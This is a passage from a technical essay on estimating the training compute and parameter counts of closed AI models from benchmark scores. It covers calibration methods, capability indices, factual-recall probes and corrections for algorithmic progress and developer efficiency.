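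The methods answer different questions. Classical calibration finds the compute at which a typical model would get the closed model's score. Inverse calibration finds the average compute of models that have that score. If every model lay exactly on the line, the answers would be the same. With scatter, and ordinary least squares for both fits, they are related by:

inverse estimate = average + R² × (classical estimate − average)

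Both estimates are in log10 FLOP, the average is the mean log10 compute of the calibration set, and R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Inverse calibration therefore always pulls the estimate towards that average, more strongly as the scatter grows.

Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table shows how much the two estimates can differ. Without GPT-4, GLM-4 and Mistral Large, the remaining 11 models have an average log10 compute of 24.6 and an average score of 39%, and R² is 0.33. The table below gives the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from these 11 models and from all 14.

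| Calibration set | Classical estimate (FLOP) | Inverse estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models | 8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| All 14 models | 2 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The classical estimate is unstable because it divides by the slope. When three doubtful models lower the slope from 7 to 4, the estimate rises more than 200-fold to an absurd value. The inverse estimate hardly changes, but it puts Claude below the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, even though Claude scored higher.

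Statisticians have discussed this choice since at least 1939, when Eisenhart published *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods*. In the late 1960s, Krutchkoff compared the methods in simulations and recommended inverse calibration because it had a smaller mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimates and true values). A reply, *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970), showed that his conclusion holds only for small samples.

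Parker and colleagues summarise two other responses. Berkson and Halperin found that in large samples inverse calibration has the smaller error only when the true value is close to the set's average. Williams objected to comparing the methods by squared error, because the fitted slope could in theory be zero, so the classical estimate has infinite variance and always does worse by that measure. Parker and colleagues reply that with a decent measuring instrument the slope is too far from zero for this ever to matter.

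Benchmarks are not decent instruments in that sense. Parker and colleagues ran simulations with three levels of noise, measured as a fraction of the change in reading over half the calibration range. At 0.01 and 0.1, classical and inverse calibration gave nearly the same results. At 0.5, the classical method broke down, with prediction intervals up to several times as wide as those of the inverse method. By the same measure, the 11 models on GPQA Diamond have a noise level of about 1, and the slope fitted to them is only about two standard errors from zero.

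More calibration points would reduce the bias in classical estimates but not in inverse estimates. In the noisiest simulations, with six calibration points and true values at the ends of the range, classical estimates were on average too far from the centre by about 0.13 of half the range, and inverse estimates were too close to it by about 0.17. With 20 points, all at the two ends, the classical bias fell to around 0.01, while the inverse bias was still 0.18.

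Osborne's 1991 review, *Statistical Calibration*, covers classical, inverse and Bayesian estimators, and Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still described the debate as unresolved. *Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* proves that neither the inverse nor the classical estimator always has the smaller error when there are several measurements for each unknown, as when a model has scores on several benchmarks.

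The choice between classical and inverse calibration depends mainly on whether the closed model resembles the calibration set. Inverse calibration is right if the model is like a random draw from the same population, as a mid-sized model from an ordinary developer might be. A high score would then partly reflect good methods or luck, so it makes sense to lower the compute estimate. Inverse calibration is also less affected by errors in recorded compute. These errors flatten the classical line, but random errors do not bias the inverse slope, because compute is the quantity being predicted.

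Classical calibration is the better choice when the slope is well established and the closed model may lie well outside the usual range. The largest closed models may lie that far out, since their developers probably used far more compute than the set's average of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Inverse calibration would pull their estimates too far toward that average. For Llama 3.1 405B, one of the 11 models in the set, it gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the true figure.

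Epoch AI's procedure is classical, but it also uses what is known about a developer's computing resources where possible. This can rule out absurd values like 2 × 10^29 FLOP without assuming that a leading company's model is average in size.

### Score-equivalent compute

A score read backwards through the classical curve gives what can be called score-equivalent compute: the compute that a typical model of the calibration set would need to reach that score. Ruan and colleagues define a close counterpart, "f-equivalent FLOPs", as the compute a model from a chosen family f would need to match a given model. They use Llama 2 as the reference family and calculate:

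log C̄ = (P − b) / w

C̄ is the equivalent compute, P is the model's capability on the task, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line that relates capability to log compute within the Llama 2 family. Choosing another family changes w and b, which gives a different estimate of equivalent compute for the same model. An imputed figure therefore means little without a description of its calibration set.

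A model's actual training compute is its score-equivalent compute divided by its relative efficiency, meaning how many times as much it gets out of its compute as a typical model in the calibration set. The two are equal only if the model is as efficient as that set. On the illustrative curve, DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B have the same score-equivalent compute, 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost six times what DeepSeek-V2 used and less than a third of what Nemotron used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have a score-equivalent compute of 10^26 FLOP and an actual compute of 3.6 × 10^25 if Anthropic was about 2.8 times as efficient as the calibration set, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether it was.

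## Combining many benchmarks into one estimate

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond gave a training compute estimate of about 10^26 FLOP, while its score on MATH Level 5 gave less than half that. Some of the gap is noise, and some may come from developers putting more effort into some skills than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found signs of such specialisation. Claude models tend to score higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their other results would predict, and several score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. An estimate based only on programming scores would probably overstate Anthropic's compute.

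Using many benchmarks averages out some of these errors. An analyst can estimate compute from each benchmark separately and combine the estimates, or combine the scores into a single measure of capability and estimate compute from that.

### The median of separate estimates

Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from each benchmark and takes the median. The made-up example below shows why the median is better than the mean. In the last column, benchmark A's questions have leaked into the closed model's training data and raised its score on that benchmark.

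| | Log10 C, no leak | Log10 C, A leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| Benchmark B | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Benchmark C | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Benchmark D | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Benchmark E | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Median | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Mean | 25.54 | 25.94 |

The leak raises the combined estimate by a factor of 1.3 with the median and 2.5 with the mean. A larger leak would raise the mean further but not the median. An absurdly high figure from a saturated benchmark, one on which the model scores close to the ceiling, would also affect the mean much more than the median.

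The median does not protect against an error that affects all the benchmarks. If a developer is unusually efficient, for example, all five benchmarks will overestimate its model's training compute, and so will the median. Errors in the recorded compute of the calibration models also affect every estimate, because every curve uses the same compute figures. If leaks inflate the estimates from at least three of the five benchmarks, the median will be one of the inflated values.

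Another weakness of the median is that it gives a noisy benchmark the same weight as a precise one. If one benchmark's estimates are typically off by 0.3 orders of magnitude and another's by 0.9, an average weighted by inverse error variance would give the first nine times the weight of the second. Even when all the benchmarks are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the median's standard error is up to 25% larger than the mean's. This loss of precision is small, and worth accepting because the median protects against one bad benchmark.

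### Principal components

The other method relies on the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues measured how strong this tendency is in their 77 models, using benchmarks that included MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

They used principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. A model's position along that direction is its first principal component, which is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is its position along the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

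The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability, because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second mainly reflects mathematics and coding, and the third mostly coding. The first component's share is probably high partly because the models differ so much in size. Among closed models of similar strength, the remaining variation could matter more.

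The first component is the measure that rises in a straight line with log compute within each family, S ≈ θ × log C + ν. Solving for compute gives:

log C = (S − ν) / θ

If a developer publishes the compute of its smaller models but not its largest, and the training recipe stayed the same, an analyst can fit θ and ν to the smaller models and extrapolate to the largest. Otherwise, θ and ν have to come from other model families.

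The main analysis covers only base models, which have had no instruction tuning, whereas developers of closed models usually offer only post-trained versions. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar results, so someone estimating compute could use components from those models instead. The method also needs a nearly complete table of scores, which is a harder problem. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs, but a table covering several years of closed models is mostly empty, because testers drop old benchmarks as new ones appear.

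### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues designed their method for tables with many gaps. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S − D)))

S is the model's capability (the paper writes it as C), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The curve has the same S-shape as the one relating score to log compute, but its formula doesn't include compute.

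Models that took both of two benchmarks provide the link between them. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

1. Model X scores 80% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
2. X scores 30% on a hard benchmark. The difficulty of that benchmark is therefore 1.39 − ln(0.3/0.7) = 2.23.
3. Model Y took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 2.23. On the easy benchmark, it would be expected to score about 90%.

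X and Y are now on one scale, although Y was never run on the easy test. In practice, Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average.

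The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 1.81, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Giving each model a single number is a simplification, as the Claude results on programming and images show. Ho and colleagues also think the fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. This could inflate the estimated capability of a model whose scores come mainly from new benchmarks.

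### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public ranking that it updates as results come in. In September 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI prepares the scores in three steps before fitting:

- It rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. Llama 3.1 405B's 51% on GPQA Diamond becomes (51 − 25)/75 = 35%.
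- It takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking or the company hosting the model.
- It drops models with fewer than four benchmark scores.

The second step makes sense for measuring a model's best performance but is awkward for estimating training compute. Longer thinking raises scores by using more compute when the model answers. A model tested in many settings also has more chances of a lucky high score.

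On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry on moving the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. The equation above is unchanged. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version produces a probability distribution for each model's capability, and the published ECI is the mean, with a 90% interval around it. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 defines the scale.

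The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence on the index. Taking the median of separate compute estimates doesn't make this adjustment, but it is still safer if one benchmark has leaked to one developer. The Bayesian version estimates noise for each benchmark as a whole, so an inflated score for one model still raises that model's ECI.

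The minimum is also stricter. A model now needs at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end show only that the model is far below or far above the benchmark's difficulty. The range of ability a benchmark can usefully measure depends on its slope. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but over about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

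### From capability to compute

Neither the stitching model nor the ECI was built to estimate training compute. Ho and colleagues used theirs to track progress and to estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency, and Epoch AI's index makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute. Getting compute out of the index takes another regression:

ECI = a + b × log10 C

log10 C = (ECI − a) / b

The constants a and b have to come from models that have both an ECI and a known training compute. Few of the largest models have known compute. The index also covers small models unevenly, which *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* attributes to Epoch AI prioritizing tests of leading models. The constants also need regular refitting. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that new results can change the score of a model whose own results haven't changed, because all models and benchmarks are fitted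 together.

Uncertainty in the index carries over to the compute estimate. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, a 90% interval from 133 to 138 in a table that predates the Bayesian version. If b were 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, to take an illustrative value, the top of that interval would imply about three times as much compute as the bottom. Differences in efficiency between developers would widen the range further. Reasoning models also complicate the fit. Since September 2024, the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year with them, compared with 6 points a year for other models, and a single line fitted to both kinds would attribute some of that difference to training compute.

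Researchers could instead add compute to the Bayesian model, treating a closed model's compute as another unknown. This would carry all the uncertainty through to the final estimate in one step. But the index would then depend on an assumed link between capability and compute, so researchers could no longer use it as independent evidence about that link.

A single number may also miss useful variation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with several separate abilities, including agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and fluid intelligence. An ability that depends mostly on pretraining could be a better guide to compute than the overall index. However, the extra detail makes the fit less stable. Four of the ten runs converged on a second solution that placed the human comparison groups slightly differently.

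### Benchmarks that track scale

The best benchmarks for estimating compute have scores that rise steeply with compute and scatter little around the trend. The typical error in log10 compute is roughly the scatter in points divided by the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute.

*A benchmark is a sensor* applies the same calculation to the ECI with a simplified model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, gives an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. At a score of 95%, the uncertainty is 4 points, because the curve has flattened.

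The relationship should also stay the same over time, since the closed model is often newer than the models in the calibration set. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this on models with published parameter counts. Li related developer-reported scores on four standard benchmarks to the logarithm of model size, then measured how much scores rose per month among models of the same size. The last row is Li's own test of obscure facts, described below.

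| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size | Drift at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| Li's test | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |

Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, hardly drifted, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning, rose by about 24 points a year without any increase in model size. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a year of that drift would look like a hundredfold increase in compute.

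The drift at fixed compute is probably smaller than that, because newer models of a given size tend to train on more text and so use more compute. For example, Llama 3 70B took about 7.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The SimpleQA result also rests on only ten models. Li's own test had an advantage because Li sorted its questions by which of a series of increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

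Even so, the results are a good reason to include a factual benchmark. Reasoning benchmarks are the most likely to make a recent model look larger than it is, and taking the median of five of them would not remove the error.

### Estimating parameters from factual recall

Li's test estimates the number of parameters in closed models. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a little-known museum opened. Earlier research estimates that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the number of obscure facts a model can recall should indicate its size.

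The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easier ones came mostly from GPT-5 and the harder ones from public databases. Many ask when an institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one piece of work. Another AI model marks the answers, and the overall score is the average over the seven levels.

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and Li uses the line to estimate closed models' parameter counts from their scores. The estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1, which scored 77.2%. The 5.4-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in parameters.

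To test the method, Li hid each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of estimates were within a factor of 3. Some were much worse. The method put Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 either way, so the range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. That range should be wider, because only two calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters.

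The results for closed models are less reliable than this test suggests. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* examined the first version of the paper, which estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. That version deducted marks for wrong answers but, contrary to its own description, didn't let the score for any level fall below zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and flattened the line. The reviewers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. The reviewers presented the new figure as evidence that the method is fragile, not as a better estimate.

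In reply, Li tried other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models and got estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper, the source of the figures above, no longer penalizes wrong answers and drops the questions that a new audit flagged. Choosing the version with the best fit doesn't solve the problem, because a line can fit the open models well and still be wrong at the top of the range, where there are few open models and the leading closed models lie.

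The reviewers did confirm one of Li's main findings, that newer models do no better on obscure facts than older models of the same size. But a score measures what a model answers, which can differ from what it has stored. Li's estimate was about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining more questions, and treats such estimates as lower bounds. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Training that improves recall could therefore raise a model's estimated size.

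Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used GPT-4o's speed and price to estimate independently that it has around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 2. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% on Li's revised test corresponds to about 390 billion. The two estimates are compatible only because both are so uncertain.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses well-known texts instead of obscure facts. The method gives a model fragments of these texts and records how often it predicts the next token correctly. Principal component analysis then reduces the results to a single index, which a fitted curve converts into a conservative lower bound on the number of parameters. The method recovered the order of sizes within developers' product ranges when applied to closed models.

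A parameter count is not enough to determine training compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, compute depends on the active parameters, whereas Li found that factual recall follows the total number more closely. Suppose a model is known to have exactly one trillion parameters in total, but the active share could be anywhere from a thirtieth to a fifth and the training data from 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute could then be anywhere from 3.0 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixteenfold range that includes the EU's threshold of 10^25.

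## Algorithmic progress: why newer models look larger than they are

The curve estimates how much compute a typical model in the calibration set would need to match a closed model's score. If the closed model is newer than that set, its developer probably benefited from algorithmic progress (better methods and data) and needed less compute than the estimate.

Two entries in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table show how big the error can be. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, with an estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42%. Someone who knew only GPT-4's compute and the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase would estimate DeepSeek-V2's compute like this:

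1. The difference in score is 42 − 33 = 9 points.
2. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that is 9/12 = 0.75 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5.6.
3. 5.6 × 2.1 × 10^25 is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, so the estimate is almost 120 times too high. Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute can't explain an error of that size. If GPT-4's compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate would still be 46 times too high. Noise in the two scores would typically change the estimate by a factor of about 2.

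The same calculation overestimates other models from 2024 too.

| Model | Released | Score | Estimate from GPT-4 (FLOP) | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 38% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 7× |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 42% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 118× |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 42% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7× |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 35% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 15× |
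| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 45% | 2.1 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 27× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 51% | 6.6 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 17× |

These errors are correlated because every estimate starts from GPT-4. If GPT-4's score was 3 points too low by chance, correcting it would shrink every overestimate by a factor of 1.8 but eliminate none of them. The models came out within about three months of each other, so the difference between 7 and 118 has little to do with time. A correction for release date can remove the part of the error that the models share, but not the differences between them.

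### Adding time to the fit

The simplest correction adds the release date to the straight-line fit:

score = a + k × log10 C + b × t

Here t is the time in years since the calibration models came out (their average release date, if they are spread over a period), k is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, and b is the number of points gained per year at fixed compute. Solving for compute gives:

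log10 C = (score − a)/k − (b/k) × t

The first term is the log of the score-equivalent compute. Writing r for b/k, the correction is:

log10 C(actual) = log10 C(score-equivalent) − r × t

The rate r is in orders of magnitude per year. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and 9 points a year at fixed compute, r is 0.75, and the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 5.6 each year.

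A single pair of models gives a poor estimate of r. If 11 months of progress caused the whole 118-fold error for DeepSeek-V2, the rate would be about 200-fold a year. Counting from GPT-4's first release in March 2023 lowers the rate to about 60-fold a year. DeepSeek was also more efficient than other developers at the time, which explains much of the error.

Using many models creates another problem, because compute and algorithms have improved together. Suppose leading models' compute grows 4.5-fold (0.65 orders of magnitude) a year and their scores rise 17 points a year. If every model in the set follows this trend exactly, the data show only that 0.65 × k + b = 17, where k is the points gained per order of magnitude of compute and b is the points gained per year from better algorithms. All the combinations of k and b below fit equally well.

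| Points per tenfold increase in compute (k) | Points per year at fixed compute (b) | r | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 1.6× |
| 12 | 9.2 | 0.77 | 5.8× |
| 8 | 11.8 | 1.48 | 30× |

For a closed model that follows the trend, the choice of row doesn't matter. If it comes out a year later and scores 17 points more, all three rows imply 4.5 times as much compute. The example already assumed that growth, so the score adds no information. If the model scores only 10 points more, the rows imply 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 times as much compute. The correction is therefore least certain for models that depart from the trend, where an estimate would be most informative.

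To separate k from b, researchers need models whose compute doesn't simply rise with release date. Models of different sizes trained with the same recipe at the same time help determine k, and models with similar compute from different years help determine b.

### How fast algorithms improve

Published rates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The last column of the table below shows how each rate would change a score-equivalent compute of 10^26 FLOP for a model released a year after the calibration set.

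| What the rate is based on | Fall in compute needed per year | r | Corrected estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | 0.45 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | 0.54 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Capability of leading models, k from model families | 6× (1–50×) | 0.78 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Capability, k and b fitted together | 20× (7–40×) | 1.30 | 5 × 10^24 |
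| Least compute to reach a fixed level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.2–1.8 | 1.7–6.3 × 10^24 |

The lowest rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the prediction losses of 231 models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that relates loss to parameters N and training tokens D. To capture progress, they let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

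effective N = N × exp(α′ × t)

effective D = D × exp(β′ × t)

Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which gives the 2.8-fold annual rate.

This rate is useful for describing past progress but probably too low for correcting benchmark scores. It leaves out improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, which can raise scores a lot without changing pretraining loss. The data also stop in 2023. The constant annual rate is partly an assumption. The researchers compared about 90 versions of their statistical model, and versions in which the benefit of extra parameters or data changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well.

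Anson Ho, that paper's first author, later studied the question again with different co-authors, using benchmark performance instead of loss. They measured capability on a scale they had built by combining benchmarks. They first estimated the slope k within the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since models in a family share a recipe. They then held k fixed and calculated how far each leading model's capability exceeded the level expected from its compute alone, and how quickly this excess grew.

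With natural logarithms, the average slope was 0.168 capability units, and leading models gained 0.297 units a year at fixed compute. The annual rate is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family | k | Gain per year at fixed compute | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
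| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but found no strong reason to exclude it. The annual gain in capability varies much less between the rows than the rate does, because the rate is the exponential of the gain divided by k. Applying a rate from one analysis to a curve with a different slope is therefore risky. For example, a 20-fold rate derived from a shallow slope will overcorrect an estimate read from a steep one.

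Ho and colleagues also tried other ways of estimating k. Fitting one line to all models with known compute, ignoring release date, gives a steeper slope of 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7-fold a year for leading models. They expect this slope to be too steep because later models had both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression that includes release date gives about 20-fold a year, but they warn that it can't cleanly separate the effect of compute from algorithmic progress. Errors in recorded compute probably also inflate this rate, because they flatten the slope, so the regression attributes more of the improvement to time.

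All these versions assume that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that the saving could be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they didn't have enough data to check. If it is larger, correcting with a rate based mainly on small models will leave the compute estimates for the largest closed models too high.

Mertens and colleagues estimated the progress shared by all developers by comparing models released in three periods, with compute and developer held constant. Reaching a given MMLU-Pro score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the average rate is about 3.5-fold a year. But models from the middle period were already as efficient as those from the last, which suggests that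 shared progress had stalled or that three broad periods are too crude to track it.

The result also changes a great deal when the sample is narrowed to the 61 larger models from major developers, the group most like the closed models of interest. In that group, the same coefficients imply a 51-fold improvement between the first and last periods, or about 11-fold a year. The slope there is shallow, perhaps partly because compute figures for large closed models are uncertain. For example, Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 60 times the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

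The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 also matters for Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that scale drives progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro rose by 2.5. They calculate that extra compute alone would have added 2.9, more than the whole gain. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 and the same slope, compute would have added only about 1.5, leaving a substantial share of the gain to better methods.

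### Catching up with an earlier model

Another way to measure progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that has reached it so far. This measure, often called catch-up progress, needs no estimate of k because it directly compares models of similar capability.

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, using ten overlapping bands of capability. In each band, they started with the first model to reach it and fitted a line through later models that set new records for low compute. The annual reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider the method quite unreliable, because few models set records in each band and two unusual ones can produce an absurd rate. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of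 the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply a 5^12-fold reduction per year, or about 240 million-fold.

The same approach gives a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure capability. The lower figure is the median across levels of the index, and the higher one is a weighted average. Rates at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year.

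There are several reasons to think these rates are too high for correcting a typical closed model:

- The method follows records for low compute, so a model whose compute figure is too low by mistake can set the trend, while one whose figure is too high usually has no effect.
- The first model to reach a level may have been unusually inefficient. Grok-3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute.
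- Later models are more likely to use extra compute when they answer, or to have had training aimed at the benchmarks.

Dropping Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a great deal of compute, lowers the weighted average from about 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. So these two models do not explain most of the result. The figures still vary widely between levels, which is a good reason not to rely on any single one.

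Even an accurate catch-up rate would describe only the most efficient model at each date. It suits a small, cheap closed model that matches an older flagship, because its developer was probably trying to save compute. The rates for leading models are a better starting point for a company's largest model, since the company may have used all the compute it had to reach a new level.

The rate also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, their estimate of shared progress over the whole period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Anyone combining several benchmarks should therefore correct each estimate with that benchmark's rate before taking the median.

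### Differences between developers at the same date

Correcting for time assumes that the closed model's developer started with the same efficiency as everyone else and has improved at the same pace. The regression by Mertens and colleagues also estimates a separate efficiency for each major developer. In their main sample, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

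These levels are averages over many models and depend on which models are included. The table below shows efficiency relative to Meta, calculated from the published coefficients, for all 809 models and for the 61 larger models from major developers.

| Developer | All models | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Google | 1.3 | 8 |
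| Anthropic | 1.8 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 31 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 52 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 9 |

In the full sample, DeepSeek appears half as efficient as Meta, but among larger models it appears seven times as efficient. OpenAI's efficiency lead over Meta grows from about 2-fold in the full sample to 31-fold among larger models. If a curve fitted to Meta's models gives an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for an OpenAI model, correcting for efficiency would lower it to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP using the full-sample ratio, or to about 10^25 FLOP using the ratio for larger models.

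The efficiency figures are least reliable for the companies that disclose the least. In the full sample, the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth to about 550 times the efficiency of small developers, even if the slope is treated as exact. This is hard to avoid because measuring a developer's efficiency requires knowing how much compute its models used. Any error in outside estimates of compute for large closed models therefore carries over into the efficiency figures.

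A single efficiency level per developer also can't show change over the two and a half years of the data. If a company started behind and then caught up, its average would make its latest models look less efficient than they were. Mertens and colleagues recognise this and count such changes among the model-specific differences their regression leaves unexplained. These differences are large, with a gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency of 41-fold on MMLU-Pro and 186-fold on MATH Level 5.

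For most closed models, treating the developer's efficiency as an unknown that widens the range of the compute estimate is safer than applying a precise correction.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

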